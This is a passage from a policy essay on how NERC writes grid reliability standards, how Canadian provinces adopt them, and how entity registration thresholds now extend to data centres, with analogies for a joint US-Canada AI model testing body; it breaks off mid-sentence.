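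The first serious test came in 2024 with a standard for inverters. Solar panels and batteries produce direct current, and an inverter converts it into the alternating current that the grid uses. Many wind turbines also connect through inverters. A short circuit on a power line can disturb the voltage for a fraction of a second, and some inverters then disconnect or briefly stop supplying power. If many plants do this together, a minor fault that the relays cleared correctly can cause a large loss of generation. Engineers use the term "ride-through" for staying connected and supplying power through such a disturbance.

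NERC published recommendations after widespread losses of solar power in November 2020 and later documented the problem in at least a dozen reports. In 2023 FERC ordered NERC to write standards for these plants, giving more than 60 directives on data, modelling, planning and performance. The ride-through standard, PRC-029-1, was due in 2024, but the drafting team could not win enough votes.

The board then used section 321 for the first time. It chose the technical conference and the 60 per cent vote, and the standard passed. NERC filed it on 4 November 2024, and FERC approved it on 24 July 2025, four years and eight months after NERC's recommendations. NERC was soon revising it. According to the New York State Reliability Council's *NERC Reliability Standard Balloting Summary* (2026), the revised version won 88.12 per cent in July 2026, although the council voted against it.

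In January 2025 the board used section 321 again, for a standard on preparing power stations for winter. The deadlines and the board's emergency power had worked, but NERC had now needed that power twice within months for standards that FERC considered urgent. Henry's *Modernization of Standards Processes and Procedures Task Force* cites the trouble with these two projects as a reason for reforming the whole process.

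### Reform in 2025 and 2026

In February 2025 the board set up the review panel. Most of its members came from the industry, including one from Ontario's Hydro One, and the rest were two NERC trustees and a non-voting FERC official. The panel found that drafting teams were stuck in a cycle of comment, revision and voting that it called "Lather, Rinse, Repeat". Voters tended to read drafts with their own audits in mind and reject drafts over particular words. Some voted no because they had not read the draft. Membership of the ballot body fell by 15 per cent between 2017 and 2024.

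The three standards that went to the board in June 2026 had very different histories:

| Standard | Subject | First ballot | Latest ballot in the June 2026 board papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIP-014-4 | Physical attacks on substations | 11.67%, July 2024 | 79.21%, May 2026 (fourth ballot) |
| EOP-004-5 | Reporting sudden losses of solar and other inverter-based power | 32.34%, September 2023 | 91.37%, January 2026 (second ballot) |
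| CIP-015-2 | Watching for intruders in control networks | 84.33%, January 2026 | 87.33%, March 2026 (final ballot) |

Voting took up little of this time. CIP-014-4 went through four 45-day comment and ballot periods, which took about six months out of two years. For EOP-004-5, almost 20 months passed between the end of an informal comment period and the start of the second formal one. The panel blames slow drafting on a shortage of volunteers with the right expertise, shifting priorities, and a procedure for replacing team members that can take two or three months.

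CIP-015-2 was much quicker and took less than eight months from the accepted request to the final ballot. It responded to a narrow FERC order about access systems, and it had a deadline. One fast project is weak evidence, but a precise assignment and a deadline probably affect speed at least as much as the voting rules do.

The panel considered several radical changes: having NERC pay contractors to draft standards, replacing the large ballot body with two representatives from each of 11 sectors (one of them Canadian), or dropping the ballot and relying on public comment, as FERC does when it makes rules. Many of the 170 responses to its survey favored keeping the ballot and the two-thirds threshold as a safeguard against poorly supported standards.

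In February 2026 the board accepted a plan that moves the ballot to the end of the process, where it confirms agreement that earlier comments and straw polls should already have produced. A new subcommittee will replace the Standards Committee and be able to pause or stop a project at any stage. *NERC’s MSPP Initiative Moves from Recommendation to Implementation* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a twice-yearly review of priorities and a faster route for urgent standards. NERC is also exploring whether an AI tool could write first drafts.

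WIRAB (2026), an advisory body for the western grid, supports measuring whether the new process improves reliability. That seems sensible given how little the 2023 changes achieved. The new rules need a two-thirds vote from the ballot body that they would reform. The ballot dates are 16 to 26 October (Texas RE, 2026). NERC plans to seek its board's approval in spring 2027, more than two years after the panel was set up.

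NERC has moved faster on data centres, including those that train and run AI models, because they can suddenly stop drawing power and unbalance the grid within seconds. It started a standards project on 16 March 2026 and plans to file the results with FERC by the end of the year. By August, NERC (2026) had published three new draft standards and changes to two existing ones for comment.

In the meantime, on 4 May, NERC issued a highest-level alert, in which it urged utilities to take seven measures and gave them until 3 August to report back. An alert does not bind utilities as a standard does, but this one reached them seven weeks after the standards project began.

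### Writing AI test protocols this way

Even the data-centre timetable would be slow for frontier AI. It allows nine and a half months for a standard to reach FERC, whose approval takes more time, and a developer can release several models in that period. Removing the companies' votes would not eliminate all of the delay. Companies have no such votes in the international network of AI institutes, yet the network took about 20 months from its launch to complete its first common guidance.

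A joint body could put only the slower-changing rules in its binding standards. These might specify which dangerous capabilities a developer must have tested, when before release the testing must happen, how hard testers must try to bring out a model's full ability, and how they must report uncertainty. A standing group of experts could then update the test questions, software and practice networks without a new vote. Similarly, R3 of CIP-014-4 requires owners to have a method for assessing risk but leaves them to develop it.

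An AI body should not give developers that much freedom. The institutes' first joint exercise showed that a model's score depends on how much help the testers give it. A developer that wanted a low score on a test of cyberattack skills could get one by giving the model little help. The expert group would need to set the method for everyone, and the binding standard would have to state clearly how much the group could change it.

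The joint exercises are also a good reason to let experts write the protocols, because small details of the set-up changed the results, and people who run such tests are more likely to notice those details than officials who don't. NERC argues that its drafting process brings out objections early, so few standards are challenged after filing and regulators can approve them sooner.

Finding experts to draft standards would be harder for a joint AI testing body than it is for NERC, which can look for volunteers among more than 1,800 registered entities and still struggles to fill some teams. There are only a few frontier developers, and they employ many of the people who know the most about their models. A joint body would probably have to pay its own drafters and borrow staff from the AI institutes and independent testing groups, with the developers' engineers as advisers.

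Giving the developers a vote is harder to defend. If five of them formed the whole ballot pool, any two could block a protocol, because the other three would have only 60 per cent of the vote. If three full-sized segments were added, perhaps for independent testers, business customers and public-interest groups, NERC's formula would give the five developers a combined weight of 0.5 out of 3.5, or one-seventh. The other segments could then easily outvote them on tests that only the developers knew how to run. Large technology groups might also qualify as both developers and customers, and so vote twice, as integrated utilities do now.

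The developers are also direct rivals. One with a large safety team might support an expensive test that a smaller competitor could not afford, while another might vote against a test to avoid delaying a launch. FERC warned in 2006 against "lowest common denominator" standards, and a vote among a few competitors would make them more likely. The governments behind an AI body would need to judge each protocol's effect on competition themselves, as FERC must for grid standards.

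Ballots do force drafters to deal with practical objections, and a company that has voted for a rule will find it harder to fight later. The first draft of the substation standard won only 12 per cent of the weighted vote, and it may well have been bad. But the later rise to 79 per cent does not show whether the drafters improved the standard or weakened it. Public comment, with a duty to answer each serious objection in writing, would provide much of the same technical information without giving companies a veto.

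In 2025, NERC's review panel discussed a different process for standards that FERC had ordered. Voters would hold a single advisory ballot and explain their positions in writing, and the board would then decide. This would suit a joint AI body better than the ordinary ballot. Developers could have the same advisory role, while governments set the deadline and decide whether to accept the result. The two governments would have to agree on who could order a standard, because under the electric regime FERC can set NERC a deadline on its own, and the Canadian authorities then have to decide what to do with the resulting standard.

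## How one standard becomes binding in two countries

No treaty obliges Canadian regulators to accept the standards that NERC files with them, and American law gives FERC authority over NERC and the power companies only "within the United States". In 2005, companies in northern Maine pointed out that they would have to follow the standards or pay penalties, while Canadian utilities in the same Regional Entity might treat them as voluntary. FERC replied that this was outside its jurisdiction and that it would work on the problem with its Canadian counterparts.

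There were many Canadian counterparts because the provinces have most of the authority over electricity. NERC's *Electric Reliability Organization Comments on Draft Outline*, a 2016 filing, calls NERC an "international regulatory authority" that respects the sovereignty of every government in North America. In practice, this means each Canadian province decides which standards bind its companies, in what form and from what date.

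### Recognition without a treaty

Canadian authorities recognise NERC through statutes, regulations, cabinet orders and memoranda of understanding (MOUs), written agreements that usually have no legal force. Nova Scotia's regulator signed one with NERC on 22 December 2006. According to Nova Scotia Power's *Standards & Codes*, NERC acknowledged the regulator's authority over the province's utilities, the regulator acknowledged NERC's role in the continental grid, and the two set out what each expected of the other. A utility's obligation to follow the standards comes from provincial law, not from the MOU, which settles how the two organisations will work together.

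The Energy and Mines Ministers’ Conference listed these arrangements in 2015:

| Authority | How it recognised NERC or its standards | Who was responsible |
|---|---|---|
| British Columbia | Utilities Commission Act | British Columbia Utilities Commission |
| Alberta | Regulation and ministerial order, 2007 | Alberta Utilities Commission |
| Saskatchewan | MOU, 2009 | SaskPower, the provincial utility |
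| Manitoba | Regulation, 2012 | Provincial government and Public Utilities Board |
| Ontario | Electricity Act, 1998, and MOU, 2006 | Ontario Energy Board |
| Québec | Agreement, 2009 | Régie de l'énergie |
| New Brunswick | MOU, 2008, and regulation, 2013 | Energy and Utilities Board |
| Nova Scotia | MOU, 2006 | Utility and Review Board |
| Lines to the United States | MOU, 2006, and federal order, 2012 | National Energy Board |

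British Columbia and Manitoba had no MOU in force then, but both now have one. NERC's *Canadian MOUs* lists 25 documents for these nine authorities, partly because some provinces have separate agreements for the regulator and the company that runs the grid.

Oversight was least independent in Saskatchewan. Provincially owned SaskPower runs nearly all of the transmission network and was also the authority responsible for reliability, so it oversaw itself.

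Two provinces had no formal regime in 2015. Newfoundland and Labrador followed its own similar procedures. Prince Edward Island gets most of its electricity from New Brunswick, and its utility had a contract with New Brunswick's utility to meet certain reliability requirements. Mexico has adopted only part of the regime. Its first national grid code, approved in 2016, included ten NERC standards, according to NERC's *North America*.

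### Four provinces that lean towards yes

Ontario made reliability standards binding in 2002 by requiring compliance in its electricity market rules. A company must accept those rules to trade or move power there. The Independent Electricity System Operator (IESO), which runs the province's grid and market, enforces them. Under the arrangement in the IESO's *Reliability Standards Framework*, market participants answer only to the IESO for compliance with NERC standards, so neither NERC nor FERC can penalise them.

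A new standard needs little further action to apply to Ontario's companies. The IESO posts it within seven days of learning of its approval, which opens a review by the Ontario Energy Board. Companies can comment earlier, through an IESO committee, while NERC is still drafting the standard. That seems a sensible time to object, because a change made then applies across the continent and Ontario does not have to maintain its own version.

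The drawback is that the IESO has to follow the standards it enforces, and the IESO division that decides whether companies have broken a standard also decides whether the IESO has. The Northeast Power Coordinating Council (NPCC), the Regional Entity for the north-east, therefore monitors the IESO from outside.

Alberta turns NERC's standards into its own. The Alberta Electric System Operator, a non-profit that runs the grid but owns none of it, studies whether each standard suits the province and recommends that the Alberta Utilities Commission approve or reject it. Natural Resources Canada's *Canada’s Electric Reliability Framework* explains that the commission must approve the recommendation unless it is technically deficient or against the public interest. Some standards, such as one on nuclear power stations, do not apply in Alberta. Approved standards become Alberta Reliability Standards,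 and a separate agency, the Market Surveillance Administrator, enforces them.

British Columbia's law favours adoption even more strongly. Since it was amended in 2008, it has required the province's utilities commission to adopt any standard needed to keep the province consistent with the rest of North America, unless the commission finds that the standard is not in the public interest.

New Brunswick separates setting standards from enforcing them. A provincial regulation recognises NERC as a standards body, while the Government of New Brunswick's *New Brunswick Compliance Monitoring and Enforcement Program* (2013) sets up the province's own programme for checking compliance. Under the programme's definitions, a possible breach becomes an alleged violation only after the provincial board has reviewed it.

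These four provinces differ in who enforces the standards and in how much work they give local officials. Alberta has to examine and restate each standard, which lets it remove parts that do not fit but creates a second text that someone must keep up to date. Ontario avoids most of that work by relying on the market rules. Its approach probably suits standards that need to take effect on the same day in both countries, while Alberta's is safer where a standard could conflict with local law.

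### Québec's separate decisions

Québec has kept the clearest line between advice from outside and decisions at home. Régie de l’énergie's *Comparaison entre le Québec et les É.-U. quant aux activités de développement* (2025) sets out the route that a NERC standard normally takes:

1. NERC's board adopts the standard and sends it to the Régie de l'énergie, the province's energy regulator, for information.
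2. FERC approves the standard for the United States.
3. Québec's Reliability Coordinator, a division of the state-owned utility Hydro-Québec, publishes it for comment by the companies it would bind.
4. The coordinator files the standard with the Régie, along with any local variant it considers necessary.
5. The Régie can hold a public hearing, at which NERC and the NPCC may make recommendations.
6. The Régie adopts the standard and sets the date on which it takes effect.

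If the Régie objects to the text, it asks the coordinator for a modified version or a new standard rather than remanding the text to NERC. A disagreement in Québec therefore need not delay anyone else, but NERC also has less reason to correct a fault that only the Régie has noticed.

The coordinator proposes local changes to rules that bind its own parent company, which puts it in an awkward position. The Régie's hearings and its power to demand a different text act as checks. Québec law defines which kinds of company the standards cover, and the Régie approves the list of those companies. NERC keeps the equivalent list in the United States.

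NERC and the NPCC work in Québec under contract. A 2009 agreement recognised them as experts, and a 2014 agreement, replaced in 2022, gave them a defined role in monitoring. The NPCC carries out audits and other checks, but the Régie decides whether a company has broken a standard and sets any penalty. The company can challenge the decision in Québec's Superior Court, and possibly then in the Court of Appeal and the Supreme Court of Canada. In the United States, the same dispute would go through the NPCC, then a committee of NERC's board, and then FERC.

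The contract also requires NERC to audit the NPCC's work in Québec if the Régie asks. This lets a provincial regulator use an American-based organisation's expertise, and have that organisation's work checked, without handing over any decision.

### One standard, two starting dates

Québec's independence has slowed its adoption of NERC standards. The first 12 took effect there only on 1 April 2015, nearly eight years after the first American set in 2007. By mid-2015 the Régie had adopted 43 standards, while about 105 were in force in the United States. The energy ministers attributed Canada's slow progress mainly to its constitutional division of powers and to the different regulatory system in each province.

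One standard shows how the gap arises. In May 2015, Hydro-Québec TransÉnergie (2015) presented proposed starting dates for a standard with four requirements. The American dates match those of BAL-003-1, which FERC had approved in January 2014. BAL-003-1 covers frequency response, the extra power that generators must supply within seconds when a large power station fails and the grid's frequency drops below 60 cycles per second.

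| Stage | United States | Québec, as proposed in May 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator's approval | January 2014 | Not yet given |
| R2, R3 and R4 take effect | 1 April 2015 | First day of the first quarter beginning at least a month after adoption |
| R1 takes effect | 1 April 2016 | 1 April 2016, or later if adoption came after that date |

The last three requirements had been binding in the United States for six weeks when Hydro-Québec gave the presentation. Even if the Régie had adopted them that day, they could not have taken effect in Québec before 1 July. The formula alone adds between one and almost four months after adoption. A standard adopted on 1 December could start on 1 January, but one adopted a day later could not start until April.

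For R1, Hydro-Québec proposed the American date so that practice would match other jurisdictions. It also rated the effort of introducing the standard, maintaining it and monitoring compliance as low, so workload is unlikely to explain the delay. The delay arose mostly because Québec normally waits for FERC before it files a standard, then holds its own consultation and makes its own decision.

The delay can also leave old rules in place. Hydro-Québec's *Reliability standards*, an online list of the standards relevant to the province, has a separate count for those that are in force in Québec but inactive in the United States. A company operating in both New York and Québec may have to follow the current version of a standard in New York and the previous one in Québec.

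Québec's direct-current links make a mismatch there less dangerous than it would be in Ontario. The long delay is therefore weak evidence on whether two parts of the same interconnection could safely operate under different rules for eight years.

### Lines that cross the border

The provincial system left a gap on the power lines that run into the United States. Ottawa regulates these lines, so provincial standards might not apply to them, and American standards might not apply north of the border. The National Energy Board's *Order for Electricity Reliability Standards* (2012) closed the gap for lines of 100 kilovolts and above, and for a few at 69 kilovolts. The Canada Energy Regulator has since replaced the board as the federal energy regulator.

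The order lists 12 subjects, such as emergency planning, staff training and vegetation, and requires each company to follow reliability standards on all of them. It does not contain a federal version of NERC's standards. A company can follow standards that a province has adopted or ones developed by NERC or a Regional Entity. It keeps a record of which standards it follows and why, and it does not need the board to approve its choice. A company that already has to report a breach to another authority can send the board a copy of that report instead of writing a second one.

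Letting companies choose which of the available standards to follow saves work for utilities such as Hydro One in Ontario, which would otherwise need to satisfy provincial and federal officials on either side of a substation. The choice is fairly safe because nearly all the standards are based on NERC's. It would be riskier if they differed greatly, since companies would have a reason to pick the easiest.

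### When regulators disagree

If each authority decides for itself, one may reject a standard that another has approved. In 2005, FERC asked what should happen if it approved a standard and a Canadian authority remanded it, and the replies fell into two groups.

The Edison Electric Institute, a trade association for American utilities, wanted the standard to stay in force in the United States while NERC dealt with the Canadian objection. Alberta largely agreed. It argued that a remand in one country should not necessarily stop enforcement in another, though a remand by FERC would send NERC back to address the concerns of every authority involved.

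National Grid, which owns power lines in the north-eastern United States, and the Midwest Reliability Organization, whose members include Canadian utilities, wanted each standard to take effect only after every affected country had approved it. National Grid warned that otherwise different rules could apply to different parts of the same grid. This is a strong engineering argument, but the rule would have let any one country block a standard everywhere, and because Québec approves standards slowly, some American standards might have been delayed for years.

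FERC did not choose between these positions in its 2006 rule. It told applicants for the role of Electric Reliability Organization to propose a way of coordinating both remands and the early work on standards. In practice, American standards have taken effect without waiting for all the provinces, as the 2007 and 2015 starting dates show. FERC also agreed that an approved standard should normally remain enforceable until its replacement is ready, so a dispute over a new version does not leave the grid without a rule.

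Several companies thought it better to prevent conflicts than to resolve them, so they wanted regulators to consult one another while NERC was still drafting a standard. American Transmission, a power-line company, argued that NERC could not judge a dispute between sovereign regulators, and that the regulators needed their own procedure for reaching agreement before any of them remanded a standard. It also wanted a guarantee that no company would face proceedings in two countries for the same breach.

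The main forum for such talks was the Bilateral Electric Reliability Oversight Group. Its terms of reference, from June 2005, were not legally binding. Participants could depart from them when they thought it necessary, and were asked only to warn the others if practical. Mexico later joined. In 2015 Canadian officials were also meeting FERC and NERC in person twice a year. The arrangement relies heavily on goodwill, although each regulator also knows that a fault in a neighboring grid could black out its own territory.

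### Seats, costs and orders

Canada's formal share of influence within NERC depends partly on how much electricity it uses. Members elect NERC's trustees through the Member Representatives Committee, and a bylaw quoted in NERC's *Membership of the MRC 2025 2027* guarantees Canada a share of its votes. The number of Canadian seats is

C = N × E_Canada / (E_Canada + E_US)

with rounding, where N is the number of voting seats and E is net energy for load, roughly the electricity that each country's customers use plus what the lines lose on the way. If Canada accounted for an eighth of the combined load, a committee of 24 would have three Canadian voters. Canada's three seats on the eleven-member board in 2015 were a larger share than that example would give it.

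NERC also divides its costs mainly by net energy for load, under principles officials from the two countries agreed on in 2005. It can bill an area for work that serves only that area, and provinces that do their own enforcement get credit for some of the NERC work they do not use. FERC cannot levy these charges in Canada, so Canadian funding depends on provincial arrangements, as the standards do.

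The measure is hard to manipulate and easy to explain. It also makes Canada a permanent minority, which would matter less if both countries had the same power over NERC's agenda. When FERC remands a standard, it can set a deadline for the revised text. Missing that deadline violates US law, and FERC can penalise NERC for it. Canadian regulators can ask NERC for a standard, but so can anyone else. Some can also remand a standard or change it within their own jurisdiction, but none can put a problem on NERC's agenda and set a deadline for addressing it, as FERC can.

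In 2005, Alberta and the Canadian Electricity Association objected to FERC's power to set deadlines. They saw the remand as a safeguard that forced NERC to work with all its regulators, so that none could impose a standard outside its own territory. They argued that a deadline from one regulator might leave no time to consult the others. FERC kept the power and promised to take account of the time that Canadian and Mexican authorities would need, but it did not promise to wait for their consent.

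The Midwest Reliability Organization also noticed that if FERC fined NERC for missing a deadline in a US order, Canadian utilities might help to pay the fine. NERC is a non-profit, so it would have to recover the money from the companies it oversees, including those in Canada.

FERC's leading role has some justification. Most of the load and most of the companies are in the United States, and a body that took orders from ten regulators could easily receive contradictory ones. A province keeps its right to refuse a standard, but provinces that sell power south are probably less free to refuse in practice than in law. Canada exported 68.4 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2014 and imported only 8.7, and Canadian utilities that trade in American markets have strong commercial reasons to follow the same rules.

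### The trade dispute

The trade war between the two countries has tested how much political strain the arrangement can take. In 2025 Ontario put a 25 per cent surcharge on its electricity exports, but it lasted only a day (Walton 2026, *US-Canada trade war threatens electricity imports, prices*). The conflict escalated sharply in July 2026, when the Trump administration imposed 50 per cent tariffs on Canadian imports, according to Tijerina (2026), *How U.S. and Canada’s energy systems are very tightly integrated*.

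On 24 August 2026 Ontario's premier, Doug Ford, said that "everything is on the table", including cutting off the province's electricity exports to the United States. The next day Canada imposed tariffs on about $20 billion of American goods but took no action on power, according to *Could Canada leave US cities in the dark* (Goldin, 2026). Experts told Goldin that American cities would not suddenly go dark if Ford carried out some form of the threat. New England's grid operator expected a cut in Canadian electricity exports to have mostly financial effects there, at least in typical weather.

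The dispute has had little visible effect on the standards. Under the Régie de l'énergie's *2026 Annual Implementation Plan*, the NPCC still monitors companies in Québec and still uses risks identified by NERC and the Regional Entities to decide which standards to check. No province appears to have withdrawn its recognition. NERC's board met in Canada in August 2025, and its chief executive, Jim Robb, called NERC "one united North American organization", according to the American Public Power Association. His statement is weaker evidence, because leaders of an organisation that depends on both countries would probably say this anyway.

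The arrangement may have survived because both governments need compatible standards as long as their grids are connected, even if they stop trading electricity. If Ontario stopped selling power to New York but left the lines connected, a fault could still spread across the border. The standards do not guarantee trade, however. In September 2025 Alberta's grid operator cut the import capacity of its lines from British Columbia, Saskatchewan and Montana to zero for several days. It cited reliability, but critics suspected that it was protecting local generators.

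### Common tests and separate decisions for AI

A joint AI testing body could copy this division of authority. It would write one set of protocols, test a model and publish or share one result. Each government would then decide under its own law whether the developer could release the model there. Québec is the closest precedent, because the NPCC gathers evidence under contract and the Régie decides what follows from it.

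Suppose the body finds that a model completes 30 per cent of a set of difficult hacking tasks. Canada will accept no more than 25 per cent, and the United States will accept up to 40. If each country decides separately, the developer can release the model in the United States but not in Canada. A joint decision would need a rule for resolving the difference. If either government could block a release, the limit would be 25 per cent. If both had to agree to block it, the limit would be 40. Two governments cannot form a majority when they disagree, so one would always have to accept the other's tolerance for risk.

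Separate decisions are much easier to agree on than a joint one. Washington briefly tried to keep new models from British testers, so it would be unlikely to let Ottawa veto an American company's product in the United States. Canada would be just as reluctant to accept a release that its own law prohibited. The two governments could start with an MOU and domestic legislation, as the provinces did, without waiting for a treaty.

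However, separate national decisions would protect Canada less well with AI than they do with the grid. A Canadian regulator can make a utility in Ontario trim its trees or install new equipment. Canada could bar a developer from selling an American model to Canadians, but someone elsewhere could still use the model to attack a Canadian hospital's computers. If the developer published the weights, even a ban on use within Canada would be hard to enforce. Ontario was in a similar position in 2003, when a blackout that began in Ohio spread to the province.

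A joint verdict with a Canadian veto would address that risk directly, but it is unlikely for political reasons. A right to object before release would be a more realistic safeguard. The joint body would send its finding to both governments at the same time, and the developer's home government would have to answer the other's objection in writing before it decided. The home government would still make the final decision, but the United States would have to take account of harm in Canada, which present arrangements do not require.

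The institutes would have to produce a single shared finding. If each ran its own version of the test, differences in method could produce different scores, as they did in the first joint exercise, and the governments would argue about measurement when they actually disagreed about risk. The finding should include its uncertainty, because a model that scores 24 per cent, give or take three points, could be above or below a limit of 25.

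Québec's timetable would not work for AI. Developers could release new models even during the wait of one to four months after adoption, and a protocol delayed by eight years would be useless. British Columbia's rule could be adapted more easily. A new protocol might take effect in both countries on a fixed date unless one government objected within, say, 30 days and gave its reasons. The previous version would stay in force during the dispute, as an approved grid standard does.

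Local variants should also be rarer in AI testing. Alberta can drop a nuclear standard because it has no nuclear stations, but no similar local difference would justify dropping a test of whether a model can break into a computer. Governments might reasonably vary the languages they test, the limits they set and the duties that follow a bad result. But if they changed the tasks or the amount of help given to the model, the scores would no longer be comparable. The federal order on cross-border power lines suggests that governments could also avoid duplicate testing by accepting a test carried out under the other country's rules. Developers should not be free to choose between the two countries' protocols, however, because they would have a strong incentive to pick the one on which their model looked safest.

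This time the United States would probably be the fragmented side. Canada already has a federal AI institute, while California, New York and Illinois have separate laws for frontier developers. If those states kept their powers, a developer might face one Canadian decision and several American ones. The common finding would still be useful, since each state could rely on it without building its own laboratory.

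NERC's formula for seats would also work badly for AI. If votes were based on the computing power or revenue of each country's developers, Canada would have almost none, although Canadians would be exposed to the same models. The governments could divide the costs by size and still have equal votes on protocols. They would also need equal rights to order a test, perhaps with a yearly limit so that neither could fill the schedule. Otherwise the American regulator would set the agenda, as FERC does, and Canada could only accept or refuse the results.

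Access to models would be the most fragile part of recognition by MOU. If the United States ended its cooperation on electricity, the provinces would still have their copies of the standards, their own enforcement powers and the power lines on their territory. But if it ended a joint AI programme, Canada might keep the test questions and trained staff but lose access to the unreleased models. An American law requiring developers to give the joint body access would be harder to undo than a promise between two institutes, and Canada would need such a law more than a formal role in judging the results.

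## Who has to comply

A law giving a joint body access to unreleased AI models would have to say which developers it covers. The grid regime sets a broad legal limit on who can be regulated, applies most standards only to what meets a narrower technical definition, and keeps a register of the companies bound by them. FERC and NERC have moved these boundaries several times, usually after equipment outside them caused problems.

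### The legal limit and the 100-kilovolt line

Section 215 gives FERC authority over "all users, owners and operators" of the bulk power system. Users are harder to identify than most owners and operators. In 2006 FERC explained that a user is generally anyone directly connected to the system who buys, sells or transmits electricity over it. A company that owns only local distribution lines can therefore be a user, although its lines are outside the system. Ordinary retail customers are not users.

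FERC refused to turn this explanation into a formal definition. It worried that the definition NERC proposed might leave out a large industrial customer that takes power directly from the high-voltage grid and could affect the grid's reliability. First and Faugust call this concern "perhaps prescient", since data centres now raise the same question.

The narrower definition covers the "bulk electric system", a term NERC had used when its standards were voluntary. It includes transmission equipment operating at 100 kilovolts (kV) or more, with some exceptions. FERC has authority over the whole bulk power system, which is broader. FERC at first proposed widening NERC's definition to include more of the lines that feed cities. Municipalities objected that this could bring in hundreds of small organisations with little effect on the grid, and in 2007 FERC accepted NERC's version for "an initial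 period".

That June, lightning struck at or near a substation in Queens, New York. Six 138 kV lines and five generators went out of service, and 137,000 customers lost power. The lines were above 100 kV, but NERC let each Regional Entity adjust its definition, and the north-eastern entity had allowed utilities to classify these lines as local distribution. Three other Regional Entities also had their own variations. FERC found that the Queens network joined the 345 kV grid at more than six points and that power flowed both in and out, which is not how a purely local network behaves.

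In 2010 FERC ordered NERC to fix its definition of the bulk electric system and recommended ending regional discretion. Some companies wanted to cover only equipment whose failure alone could cause cascading outages. FERC replied that this test would have left out the lines that started the 2003 blackout. NERC's new definition, filed in 2012, kept the 100 kV threshold and added five inclusions, four exclusions and a way to request individual exceptions. FERC kept the power to decide whether equipment is local distribution, because that determines how far its legal authority extends.

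NERC expected many requests for exceptions, but by July 2017 it had approved only six to exclude equipment and 36 to include it. A simple cutoff with exceptions seems to have been workable, although power equipment changes far more slowly than AI models do.

### The registry and the materiality clause

NERC's registry lists companies by function, such as generator owner or transmission operator. Each standard names the functions it covers, so a company's functions determine its duties. Size thresholds exclude most small companies. The thresholds for generators are in megavolt-amperes (MVA), a unit of electrical capacity similar to the megawatt.

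| Equipment | Size | Connection or operating voltage |
|---|---|---|
| Transmission equipment | Any | 100 kV or more |
| Single generating unit | Above 20 MVA | 100 kV or more |
| Whole power station | Above 75 MVA | 100 kV or more |
| Smaller wind, solar and other inverter-based plants | 20 MVA or more in total | 60 kV or more |
| Data centres, as proposed in August 2026 | 50 megawatts or more | 100 kV or more |

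A gas plant with three 18 MVA units connected at 138 kV falls below both generator thresholds, because no unit exceeds 20 MVA and the plant totals only 54 MVA. With five such units, the plant would total 90 MVA, which is above the threshold for a whole plant, and its owner would have to register. The owner of a 54 MVA solar farm must also register, under a category that NERC created in 2024.

A company below the thresholds may still have to comply. Under the registry's materiality clause, NERC will register "any entity reasonably deemed material" to the reliability of the bulk power system. NERC at first encouraged companies to come forward, and the Regional Entities wrote to other companies they intended to register. A company that disagrees with its registration can appeal within NERC and then to FERC.

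The registry has usually held well over a thousand companies and public bodies, but there have been only about 35 appeals since 2007. Companies took about ten of them to FERC, which had decided nearly all by 2013. This suggests that most companies could tell whether the rules covered them, though some small ones may have found it cheaper to comply than to appeal.

NERC had applied the materiality clause to companies one at a time, which worked poorly for wind and solar plants. A small solar farm has little effect on the grid by itself, but many such plants can disconnect together after the same fault, the problem that led to the inverter ride-through standard. In 2022 FERC ordered NERC to register the owners and operators of plants that had a material effect in aggregate. NERC estimated that its new threshold would cover about 97.5 per cent of the inverter-based plants on the bulk power system.

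### Data centres

Regulators have usually treated electricity demand as something for utilities to plan around, according to the National Law Review's *Could Data Centers Become the Next NERC-Regulated Entities?* (2026). Data centres are different because their computers can drop or resume huge loads in a fraction of a second, whereas an aluminium smelter changes its demand slowly enough for grid operators to react.

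On 16 July 2026 FERC gave NERC until 31 December to file standards for what it calls computational loads, along with rules for registering the companies responsible for them. FERC's *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026) also requires a plan for further standards by 1 March 2027. NERC had already promised to file by the end of the year, but FERC wanted more certainty than a voluntary timetable offered. FERC let NERC decide the size threshold.

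Six days later, about 3.8 gigawatts of data-centre load in the area of the Virginia utility Dominion dropped off the grid after protective equipment had cleared a fault normally. Ampyx Cyber's *NERC Computational Load Registration* (2026) reports that the regional grid operator, PJM, restored the balance in nine minutes; the limit is thirty. PJM found no significant effect on reliability but recorded large swings in voltage and frequency.

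NERC's first draft, in April, would have registered sites of 20 megawatts or more connected at 60 kV or more, if at least 1 megawatt served computing. After receiving comments, NERC (2026) published a revision on 19 August that split the new category into owners and operators and raised the thresholds to 50 megawatts and 100 kV.

Brinckman (2026), in *NERC Computational Load Standards*, reports that existing data centres and those due by the end of 2027 would draw 79,502 megawatts in total. A threshold of 75 megawatts would cover 80 per cent of this load. The revised threshold of 50 megawatts would cover 68,228 megawatts, or 86 per cent, but would still leave out about 11,300 megawatts, three times the load that dropped in July. The excluded sites are presumably scattered and so less likely to fail together, although people once said the same of small solar farms.

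The first three standards mostly concern information and communication. Owners would have to supply data for grid studies and install equipment that records disturbances, and control rooms could give data centres operating instructions. These standards would not stop a data centre from disconnecting during a brief voltage dip. *NERC Computational Load Update* (Meier, 2026) lists a ride-through requirement as a high priority for the next round of standards.

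The standards passed their final ballot by mid-October (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*), and NERC submitted its proposal to FERC in November (Patel, 2 December 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). Data centres are therefore close to becoming registered entities, but the new categories cannot bind them in the United States until FERC approves the proposal. Brinckman expects approval in early 2027. IFP (2026), a think tank that wants faster action, thought binding duties unlikely before 2028. In Canada, each province would still have to decide whether its own data centres must comply.

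Some owners may challenge their registration. A data centre that buys electricity at retail from a local utility could argue that it is not a user of the bulk power system. A federal appeals court upheld the 100 kV definition in 2015, partly because courts then deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. The Supreme Court ended that deference in 2024, so FERC might find it harder to make its case now.

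### Setting thresholds for AI

The thresholds for training compute in California and Europe work much like the 100 kV threshold. A developer can tell in advance whether the law covers it, and nobody has to judge how dangerous the model is. Revenue thresholds spare companies that could not afford the paperwork, but they are less closely related to risk, because a small company's model can be as useful to an attacker as a large one's.

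IFP argues that models with published weights, and Chinese models, are on average only months behind the frontier in cyberattack capabilities. It cites tests by the security firm AISLE, in which small, cheap open models found many of the software flaws that Anthropic highlighted when announcing its Mythos model. But AISLE first isolated the relevant code for the small models, and finding where to look can be much of the work. The tests therefore show that small models can do part of an attacker's job, but not that they match Mythos.

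Compute also becomes a poorer guide over time. A 138 kV line carries power in much the same way as it did in 2007, but developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less training. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every h months, the amount needed after t months is

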